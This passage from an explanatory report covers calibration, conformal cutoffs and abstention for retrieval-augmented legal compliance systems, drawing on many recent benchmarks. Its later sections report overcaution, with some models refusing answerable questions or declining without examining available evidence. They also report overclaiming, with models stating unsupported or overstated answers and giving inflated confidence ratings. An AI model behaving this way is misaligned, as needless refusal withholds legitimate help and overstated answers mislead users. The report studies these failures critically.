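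These models had no special calibration training, but part of their ordinary training raises this same probability for the correct order. The probability also depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of −5 and −7 also give 0.88, so a reranker can assign a high probability that one financial rule is closer to the canteen question than another when neither applies. The test could not detect this problem because it leaves out pairs with equal grades, which excludes any question with only irrelevant passages.

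Jev is closer to what a compliance system needs, because it can give the probability of each relevance grade from 0 to 3 for a single passage. Adding the probabilities of grades 2 and 3 would directly estimate the probability that the passage is relevant. Wu and colleagues used the grade probabilities for ranking and for comparing pairs, so their results do not show whether that estimate is calibrated.

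Tae and Lee studied systems that label each result, for example as relevant or not relevant, and state a confidence in the label. They found that even when confidence is calibrated overall, accuracy at the same confidence can differ greatly between labels. Suppose that "relevant" verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 95% of the time, and "not relevant" verdicts with the same confidence are correct 65% of the time. If the two verdicts are equally common, 80% are correct overall, so the confidence is calibrated. But if a team discards the "not relevant" passages, 35% of the passages it discards at that confidence would be relevant.

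Their method, label-wise monotone projection, leaves the verdicts unchanged and learns a separate curve for each label that maps calibrated confidence to the chance that the verdict is correct. They tested it on six datasets from web search, product search and document retrieval. On Alloprof, which pairs questions with documents, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.044, but the score for how well confidence singles out wrong verdicts stayed at 0.443 out of 1. The separate curves raised that score to 0.761.

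Tae and Lee also simulated a system that accepts its 70% most reliable verdicts and sends the rest for review. The separate curves raised the accuracy of the accepted verdicts by 10.1 percentage points on Alloprof and by 4.7 on average, but lowered it by 0.3 on SciDocs, a set of scientific documents. The gains may be smaller with a good reranker, since these verdicts came from simple models that were right between 39% and 78% of the time. With only two labels, Platt scaling might fix much of the problem through its constant *b*, but Tae and Lee did not include it in their comparison.

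Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, asked language models to rank 100 passages and then estimate the quality of the ranking. On TREC questions from 2019 to 2022, Qwen2.5 models of several sizes stated a confidence above 0.8 for most questions, regardless of how good the ranking was. Larger models did not clearly do better.

Guo and colleagues therefore tested agreement between repeated rankings as another measure of confidence. They had each model produce one standard ranking and 20 more with some randomness. If the standard ranking and another share seven of their first ten passages, their agreement is 0.7. The confidence is the average agreement over the 20 rankings. They compared this with QPP-Gen, a method that has a language model judge each ranked passage separately. The table shows results for the largest Qwen2.5 model. Correlation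 measures how well the estimate separates questions with good rankings from those with bad ones.

| Quality being estimated | Method | Correlation with actual quality | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first ten that is relevant | Agreement | 0.454 | 0.171 |
| Share of first ten that is relevant | QPP-Gen | 0.544 | 0.251 |
| nDCG | Agreement | 0.394 | 0.150 |
| nDCG | QPP-Gen | 0.295 | 0.212 |

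Agreement was usually better calibrated, but a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. If it always ranks Annex III low for the gas-supply question, agreement will be high and the annex will still be missing. Agreement can also be low because many passages are relevant and the model may choose different ones each time.

Training a reranker to assess its own rankings worked better. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to output a ranking followed by a list of ones and zeros, marking each of the top passages as relevant or not. Its correlation was 0.545 and its ECE 0.188, compared with 0.494 and 0.217 for QPP-Gen with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. All the rerankers tested date from 2024, so current models may assess their own rankings more accurately.

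These estimates describe the quality of a whole ranking. The nDCG in this study counts only the relevant passages among the 100 candidates, so a ranking can score well even if the first search missed a needed provision. A list of ones and zeros labels each passage as relevant or not, but it doesn't give the probability that the label is correct.

### A cutoff with a known failure rate

Conformal prediction offers a way to choose a cutoff without first turning scores into probabilities. Suppose a compliance team has 99 questions and a lawyer has listed every needed passage for each. The procedure is short:

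1. Run the retriever on each question and record the lowest score among its needed passages.
2. Sort the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 10th smallest as the cutoff, and keep every passage that scores at least that much for a new question.

The program then has at least a 90% chance of keeping all the passages needed for the new question. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its lowest needed score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The program loses a needed passage only if that score is below the cutoff, which means it is among the ten lowest. The chance of this is 10%, or less if some scores are tied.

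*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) gives a general proof and the minimum number of labelled examples, which is 1/α − 1 for a failure rate of α. A team therefore needs at least 9 labelled questions for a 10% failure rate and 99 for 1%. At these minimums, the cutoff depends entirely on the lowest score.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. But a poor retriever gives some needed passages very low scores, so the cutoff has to be low and the prompt fills with irrelevant text. The same happens when scores run higher for some questions than for others, because one cutoff has to suit them all.

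A team can avoid those differences by using ranks. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) records the rank of the first acceptable passage for each labelled question, then uses the same procedure to choose *k* so that the first *k* results are likely to include at least one acceptable passage. A compliance team would instead record the rank of the last needed passage. But a rule based on ranks always returns *k* passages, even for the canteen question, while a score cutoff can return none.

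The cutoff can't recover a passage that an earlier step dropped. If a needed passage is missing from the candidates, the team has to treat its score as lower than any other. Once this happens for ten or more of the 99 questions, no cutoff can provide the 90% guarantee. In the Korean test, even the best retriever's first ten results missed at least one needed passage for more than half of the questions. A team with similar rules would need a much longer candidate list or have to apply the cutoff to the whole corpus.

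The 90% is an average over possible sets of labelled questions. With one particular set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The 90% also averages over easy and hard questions. Suppose 80% of questions need one provision, and the program keeps it 98% of the time. If the other 20% need about six provisions, and the program keeps them all only 58% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

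Separate cutoffs for different kinds of question would correct this, but each kind needs its own labelled set. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns language models that call other software, shows that a group's failure rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share. If a group makes up 20% of questions, an overall failure rate of 10% could mean failures on half of that group's questions. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each subject area in a search system. A program must first guess the area, and wrong guesses weaken the guarantee.

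### Conformal cutoffs in RAG

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to remove irrelevant text before it reached the generator. They split retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scored each by either cosine similarity or a GPT-4o rating. Another language model labelled the snippets as relevant or not, and people reviewed a tenth of the labels. The questions used to choose the score cutoff were on different topics from the test questions.

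The filter kept at least the intended share of relevant snippets on two test collections. On one of them, NeuCLIR, with a target of keeping 90% of relevant snippets, it removed 35% of the text when using cosine scores and 58% when using GPT-4o's ratings. Answer quality was 0.70 with either kind of score and 0.69 without filtering, so the main gain was a shorter prompt.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report that a fixed minimum cosine of 0.50 kept only 76% of relevant snippets while removing the same 35% of the text. This comparison is hard to interpret because a conformal cutoff on cosines is also a fixed minimum cosine, and two such cutoffs that remove the same amount of text from the same results should keep nearly the same snippets. Differences in how they averaged the results might explain part of the gap. Conformal prediction helps a developer choose the cutoff, but it doesn't make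 the underlying score better at separating relevant text from irrelevant text.

Their guarantee applies to each relevant snippet, not to the full set a question needs. As with retrieval, a 90% chance of keeping each of six provisions can leave little more than an even chance of keeping all six. A compliance team should therefore calibrate by question, as in the example with 99 questions.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much that choice matters. Their program checks a claim against a pool of passages and returns one set that supports it and another that contradicts it. This could suit rules with exceptions. For example, Article 27(1)'s general duty supports the claim that the contractor needs an assessment, while the exemption is evidence against it. Jenkins and Cardei chose some cutoffs to keep at least one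 supporting passage and others to keep all of them, with a 90% target in both cases. VitaminC and FEVER are collections of claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

| Claims | Aim of the cutoff | At least one kept | All kept | Passages returned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | At least one | 92.1% | 45.7% | 3.26 |
| VitaminC | All | 99.5% | 91.6% | 8.31 |
| FEVER | At least one | 83.3% | 76.6% | 0.64 |
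| FEVER | All | 93.5% | 87.9% | 1.14 |

On VitaminC, a cutoff that met the easier target lost some of the evidence for more than half the claims. Keeping all the evidence took about two and a half times as many passages. On FEVER, results missed the 90% target even though the labelled claims and the test claims came from the same dataset. Jenkins and Cardei attribute this to differences between the Wikipedia pages behind the two groups of claims. The gap for supporting passages shrank when they shuffled the claims before splitting them into the two groups.

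They also ran a small test with a real search and a language model that wrote the answers. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims in those answers, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The program didn't abstain on any of the 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them. A conformal cutoff controls only how often a search loses needed passages that exist, so it doesn't limit how often irrelevant passages get through when there are no needed ones.

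The program scores each passage separately, so it also has difficulty with passages that are evidence only when read together. On its own, Annex III, point 2, neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the contractor. It might get low scores for both support and contradiction, and a cutoff low enough to keep such passages would let in many others.

Other recent work applies conformal prediction elsewhere in the pipeline. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses it to label retrieved passages as trusted at an error rate the user chooses, and *CAS* (2026) applies it to agents that search repeatedly. *URAG* (2026) uses it to produce sets of possible answers, which concerns confidence in the final answer rather than in the passages.

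### What happens when the rulebook changes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning every order of the labelled questions and the new one is equally likely. An amendment can break exchangeability by changing the provisions, which of them a question needs, or which questions people ask.

Suppose a team chose its cutoff from 99 questions about the AI Act in May 2026. The method allows at most nine of them to have a needed passage below the cutoff, and we assume exactly nine do. After the July amendment, a lawyer rechecks the list and finds that six more questions, including the gas-supply question, need a new paragraph, such as Article 6(1b), that scores below the old cutoff. The old cutoff now excludes a needed passage for 15 of the 99 questions, or 15%. Resetting the cutoff to the new 10th smallest score restores the 90% rate for questions like these.

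A program can rescore the old questions against the amended text in minutes, but only a lawyer can update the lists of needed provisions. Neither step covers new kinds of questions, such as how the new Article 4a applies to sensitive data. Nobody would have asked that in May, because the article did not exist.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives a limit on the damage:

$$\text{new failure rate}\leq\alpha+\text{TV}$$

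The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old questions and its probability under the new ones. If 85% of the new questions come from the same source as the old ones and 15% are of a new kind, TV is at most 0.15. The failure rate could then rise from 10% to as much as 25%. This limit is useful only if the team has a good estimate of how much the questions have changed.

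If users ask the same kinds of questions but in different proportions, a team can give more weight to labelled questions of the kinds that have become more common. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes such a method and warns that large weights may require many more labelled examples. Weighting doesn't help with Article 4a, because there are no old questions about it to weight.

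When Jenkins and Cardei chose a cutoff on FEVER and used it on VitaminC, it kept a supporting passage for only 77.9% of claims, against a target of 90%. A cutoff chosen on VitaminC and used on FEVER gave 93.5%, but a firm can't know in advance which way the error will go. Converted probabilities have the same weakness, since Platt scaling and the other methods are also fitted to old questions.

A team can check a cutoff after an amendment by labelling a fresh sample of, say, 50 real questions. If the true failure rate is still 10%, about 5 questions should lose a needed passage, and the chance of 10 or more failures is only about 2.5%. Ten failures would therefore be a strong reason to choose a new cutoff. But if the true rate has risen to 15%, the chance of 10 or more failures is still only about one in five, so a sample of this size will usually miss a moderate increase, though it can detect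 a large one.

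## Can a system tell that its evidence is insufficient and decline to answer?

A system can often detect when the retrieved passages plainly lack an answer, and one sentence in the prompt can be enough to make it decline. Systems do much worse when a single provision in a chain is missing or when two passages conflict. Most ways of making a model decline more often also make it refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

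### A property of the whole set

Scoring passages one at a time cannot show whether together they contain enough evidence to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore judge the question together with all the retrieved text. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

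In one of their examples, the question is where Bob was born. A text that gives only his mother's birthplace is insufficient. A text that says in one place that his mother is Alice and in another that all of Alice's children were born in New York is sufficient, although neither statement answers the question alone. Similarly, Article 27(1) and Annex III, point 2, answer the question about the gas contractor's impact assessment only when read together.

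The definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can apply it to a live question. But a text can be sufficient and still be wrong. For example, a copy of the AI Act from May 2026 supports a definite answer on when the high-risk rules start to apply, but that answer is now outdated.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether each of 115 texts contained enough information to answer the question paired with it, and its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time. They then used the model to sort questions from three general-knowledge datasets by whether the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, models from 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time.

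Some of those right answers came from the models' training, and others from luck. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and many compliance questions are yes-or-no, including whether the contractor needs an assessment. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on some questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the documents, and deducts points for any attempt to answer them, even if the answer is true. This scoring suits compliance work, where an answer without a supporting provision is hard to defend.

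### When an answer is worth the risk

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering is worth on average

$$p-c(1-p)$$

This is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the system should always answer. If the penalty equals the gain from a right answer, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 0.5. If the penalty is nine times the gain (*c* = 9), this threshold rises to 0.9.

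If abstaining has a value *r* other than zero, the threshold becomes (*c* + *r*)/(1 + *c*). Passing the question to a lawyer who usually settles it might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. If abstaining does harm, for example because a filing deadline passes, *r* is negative and the threshold falls.

The penalty for a wrong answer can also depend on which answer the system gives. A contractor who carries out an unnecessary impact assessment loses time and money, but one who skips a required assessment breaks the law. A compliance team could set *c* at 3 for "yes, you need one" and 19 for "no, you don't", which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95.

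LiveRAG, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, used a scale with a much milder penalty for wrong answers. Ran, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* that "I don't know" scored 0 and an incorrect answer −1. Their best configuration averaged 1.75 on this scale in their own tests, so a good answer must earn more than 1. If it earns 2, a system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one in three.

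Ran and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the generator to reply "I don't know" when the documents lacked the answer, but they won the competition with a simpler prompt that omitted this instruction. The choice of prompt made no significant difference in their tests. The human scores used for the final ranking ran from 0 to 2, with no negative values, so a compliance team that copied the winning system would get one tuned for a setting where wrong guesses lost no points.

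### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose the right answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

1. The generator answers the question and estimates the probability that its answer is right. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and had the model judge correctness five times. For paid models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and kept the likelier one.
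2. A smaller model labels the retrieved text as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, combines the two numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system gives the answer if the prediction is favourable enough and abstains otherwise.

Written as a chance of being right, the prediction is

$$\hat p=\sigma(w_1\times\text{confidence}+w_2\times\text{sufficient}+b)$$

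Suppose the fitted weights are *w*₁ = 4, *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −2, and the model's confidence is 0.8. The prediction is 0.90 with sufficient context and 0.77 without it. A team whose threshold is 0.85 would show the first answer and withhold the second.

Combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was for the open model Gemma 27B on HotpotQA. The same model showed no gain on Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions, because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

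For this method, Joren and colleagues replaced Gemini with a cheaper rater that could read only about 1,600 tokens at a time. They split the retrieved text into pieces and called the whole sufficient if any one piece was. This loses the main advantage of their definition. If Article 27(1) and Annex III fell into different pieces, the rater could find each piece insufficient and miss that the two together settle the question. A rater that reads all the passages at once would avoid this.

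### Which signals predict a wrong answer?

Using retrieval scores to detect insufficient evidence would take less computation than running a second model. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a question-answering system for tax that abstains if the best passage's similarity to the question is below a threshold. This can catch questions the corpus doesn't cover, but it would miss the gas-supply question with the annex missing, because Article 27(1) matches that question well.

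Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, tested other signals. The system starts with five passages, writes an answer and computes its confidence in it. If the confidence is below 0.6, it adds five passages and tries again, for up to three rounds. The confidence is a weighted sum:

$$0.7\,S_1+0.05\,S_2+0.25\,S_3$$

*S*₁ is the model's certainty. For open models, this can be the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, it is the share of three sampled answers that agree. *S*₂ is the similarity between the answer and the retrieved text, and *S*₃ is the variance of the reranker's scores.

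Kamthan measured how often each signal was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With Claude Haiku, the model's certainty scored 0.77 to 0.78. Similarity between answer and evidence scored 0.35 to 0.37, so it was higher for wrong answers more often than for right ones. Kamthan attributes this to the difference in length between answers of a few words and passages of a hundred or more.

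The variance of the reranker scores had the opposite meaning from what Kamthan expected. The first version subtracted it, assuming that widely spread scores indicated uncertainty, and scored 0.43. Adding it raised the result to 0.57, which is still weak. The average reranker score did no better, at 0.55.

On 200 trivia questions, 57.6% of the 139 high-confidence answers exactly matched the expected answer, compared with none of the 61 low-confidence answers. Some of this difference may come from wording. The test counted "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong when the expected answer was "Wichita", and wordy answers are also more likely to vary between samples. For the gas-supply question, a model without the annex could answer "yes" all three times and be scored as fully certain.

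Checks based on the finished answer have a similar weakness. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares sufficient and insufficient sets of passages from fabricated news stories, so that models can't answer from memory. Four methods that judged the evidence from a generated answer picked the sufficient set only 50% to 52% of the time. The paper argues for checking the passages before generation, which also avoids generating an answer that the system will discard.

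A stricter rule, used in the research assistant *MuninAI* (2026), requires the model that reads the documents to quote a supporting sentence or abstain. This prevents unsupported answers, but it can't detect a missing exception. A model that wrongly told the contractor to carry out an assessment could still quote the general duty in Article 27(1) word for word.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also change the model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. An answer earns

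$$\pm 1-0.5\,(\text{confidence}-y)^2$$

The first term is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *y* is 1 or 0 accordingly. The confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer scores −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3.

The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model does when it tries. For each training question, the program samples a group of responses and counts the right and wrong answers among them. From these counts it estimates the probability *q* that the model's accuracy on this question is below 0.5. Abstaining earns

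$$0.5\,(2q-1)$$

If one answer is right and five are wrong, *q* is 0.94 and the reward for abstaining is 0.44. With five right and one wrong, the reward is −0.44. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

The training reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average. The table shows its effect on answers by converting the published measures into shares of questions for the 8-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. TruthRL is an earlier method that always gives abstaining a reward of 0. The last two columns apply the cost rule to 100 questions.

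| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points if *c* = 1 | Points if *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | −9 | −302 |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 14 | −141 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 14 | −82 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL lost about one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. If right and wrong answers count equally, the two systems perform about the same. If a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a right one, CalibraRL is clearly better, but a system that never answered would beat all three. These are small models, and a larger one would make fewer mistakes to begin with.

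To suit a user with *c* = 9, a developer would need to increase the penalty for wrong answers as well as raise the 0.5 in the definition of *q* to 0.9. Abstaining can never earn more than 0.5, and a well-calibrated model that is right 80% of the time earns slightly more than that by answering. Without the larger penalty, training would still push the model to answer at that level of accuracy.

### How well do models decline?

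*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with questions that models could answer and uses language models to alter the evidence. It defines 176 kinds of alteration in six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts can't settle. Each group has three strengths of alteration. A weak alteration leaves the question answerable, so a good system should still answer it, but should decline when the alteration is stronger. Several models checked each altered example, and the benchmark includes only those that every model approved.

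A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. With one document per question, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%. The models declined more often than this, because these figures exclude refusals that gave the wrong reason. They often blamed missing information when the problem was something else.

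When prompted for a confidence rating, the models gave the highest possible one for more than 73% of their responses, but only 40% to 69% of those were right. A team therefore can't use these ratings as *p* in the cost rule. If 60% of the answers were right and *c* = 9, each answer would lose 3 points on average.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces questions, called CRUMQs, that come closer to the gas-supply question with the annex missing. A program gathers recent articles on topics that a corpus covers and combines pieces of them, sometimes with pieces from the corpus. A language model then writes a question that needs several of the pieces. Some questions have no support in the corpus, while for others the corpus has all but one essential fact. The program searches the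 corpus with each question and discards any question that the top ten passages answer.

Systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o responded acceptably to only 23% to 28% of these questions, and did worse as the number of steps grew. Some answers were still correct, with 12% to 19% matching the expected answer, presumably because of the models' training. But all the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier.

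In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested ten newer models on US case law in October 2026. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick what that earlier case decided from five options or choose "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. The table shows how often four of the models picked an option when none was right, and how often they chose "none of these" when an option was right.

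| Model | Picked an option when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, so a user can adjust its threshold. The other three are inexpensive models that Demir ran with minimal reasoning. A flagship model with more reasoning may do better, although extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra reasoning tokens, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

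*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The searchable corpus ends in March 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only later. Without retrieval, the models correctly declined to answer 17.1% of these 300 questions on average. With one search, they declined 56.4%. Letting them search up to twice more lowered the figure to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

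Repeated searching can lead a system to answer a question it should decline. A system needs a second search to follow a cross-reference from Article 27(1) to Annex III, but each new search also brings in more text that looks relevant. In one case, a model declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. A compliance system with an outdated corpus could similarly answer a question about the new Article 4a from the old Article 10(5).

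### What needless refusals cost

A system can avoid every wrong answer by refusing everything, so a low error rate alone is weak evidence that it can tell when its evidence is insufficient. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but tried to answer only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

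Some of the strongest recent models also decline to answer too early. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about satellite images and lets them reply that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-6 Astra gave this reply in 38.8% of its attempts at answerable questions that require recognising something in an image, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. In such cases, the model has not looked at the available evidence. A compliance system should therefore look up the provisions cited in the documents it has retrieved before it declines to answer.

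Employees may also work around a refusal by rewording the question until the system answers, or by asking a public chatbot that has no access to the firm's rules. The threshold for answering can account for this. Suppose *c* = 9 and 30% of the people who get a refusal turn to a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. Each of them loses 3 points on average, so a refusal is worth −0.9 instead of 0, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

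That calculation is a reason to answer somewhat more often, but making refusals useful is better. If most of these people got a quick reply from a colleague instead, the system could keep its threshold high without driving them elsewhere.

### Three replies to keep apart

"No answer" can mean three different things to a compliance user, each calling for a different next step.

| Reply | What the system needs to support it | What the user can do |
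|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The provisions that set the rules' scope, and facts that fall outside it | Treat it as an answer |
| The search found no rule | A record of the documents searched, their dates and the search terms | Look elsewhere or ask someone |
| The rules found conflict | Both provisions, with their dates and legal rank | Ask a lawyer which one prevails |

The payment-confirmation question from the AI Act challenge should get the first reply, because the firm's use of AI isn't classed as high-risk. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is sufficient if it includes the provisions that show this. The canteen question should get the second reply, because the Abu Dhabi rules contain nothing on it. A food hygiene law may well apply, but it isn't in the corpus.

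When a search fails to find something, models often claim that it doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives in *Minecraft*, an item missing from their older corpus. One model replied that the item was not recognised in the game and so gave no protection. They did not count such replies as correct abstentions, because a gap in old documents can't establish that something doesn't exist today. A compliance system would make the same mistake if it told a firm that it had no duty because the corpus predated the law that created the duty.

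A sufficiency label doesn't distinguish conflicting sources from missing evidence, so a system needs a separate reply for conflicts. Searching again can find missing evidence but will not resolve a contradiction. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction in its test and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest.

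Some apparent conflicts disappear when the system checks dates and authority. If the corpus holds the May and August 2026 versions of the AI Act, they disagree about when the high-risk rules start to apply, and the later version prevails. If a manual contradicts an act, the act prevails. The system should report a conflict only if it remains after these checks, and it should quote both provisions so that a lawyer can start from them.

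### Partial answers and referral to a person

When a system lacks evidence for only one part of a question, refusing the whole question withholds answers it could support. If the search for the gas-supply question misses Annex III, the system can still state that the contractor becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own brand on it. It can also report that Article 27(1) requires an impact assessment unless the use falls under point 2 of Annex III, and that it could not find that text. The reader can then settle the matter in a minute by opening the annex.

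*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models with three-part questions on subjects including UK immigration and university admissions. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Mohammadi then added two sentences, one telling the model to use only the material and one asking it to point out anything missing. The rate fell to zero, and the model still answered every part that the material covered. The rate for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90% to 6%, but it withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

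In the remaining errors, which were less visible, the models overstated their source, turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A stricter judge model found unsupported additions, including overstatements, in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. In law, a dropped "unless" or "most" can change who has a duty. The study is small, with 30 cases by one author. The material was also already in the prompt, so the study doesn't test whether a system can detect that its own search missed something.

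A team should also check that its own tests accept conditional answers, which the AI Act challenge marked as wrong on two questions.

Sometimes the missing evidence is a fact about the user. The contractor's AI system's risk classification depends on whether it serves as a safety component, which no search of the law can reveal. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without a lawyer often don't know which facts matter, and cites an experiment in which models assumed the missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time. The retrieval system should ask what the contractor's AI does before classifying it.

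A second model can help identify questions that the system can't settle and that should go to a person. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if an inexpensive decision model chose the same option, and sent the rest for review. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but unnecessary reviews, where the right option was already among the choices, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

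For every 1,000 questions, the check prevents 90 wrong citations and adds 97 unnecessary reviews. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, and in legal work it usually does far more. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as harmful, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. A firm could manage that much review for a few difficult questions a week, but not for thousands a day.

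The reviewer's job is easier if the referral includes the question, the provisions found and the specific gap or conflict. A lawyer can answer "Does point 2 of Annex III cover gas supply?" much faster than the original question. The team can also add the lawyer's answer to the system as a labelled example, which helps them estimate how often the system's answers are right at each confidence level.
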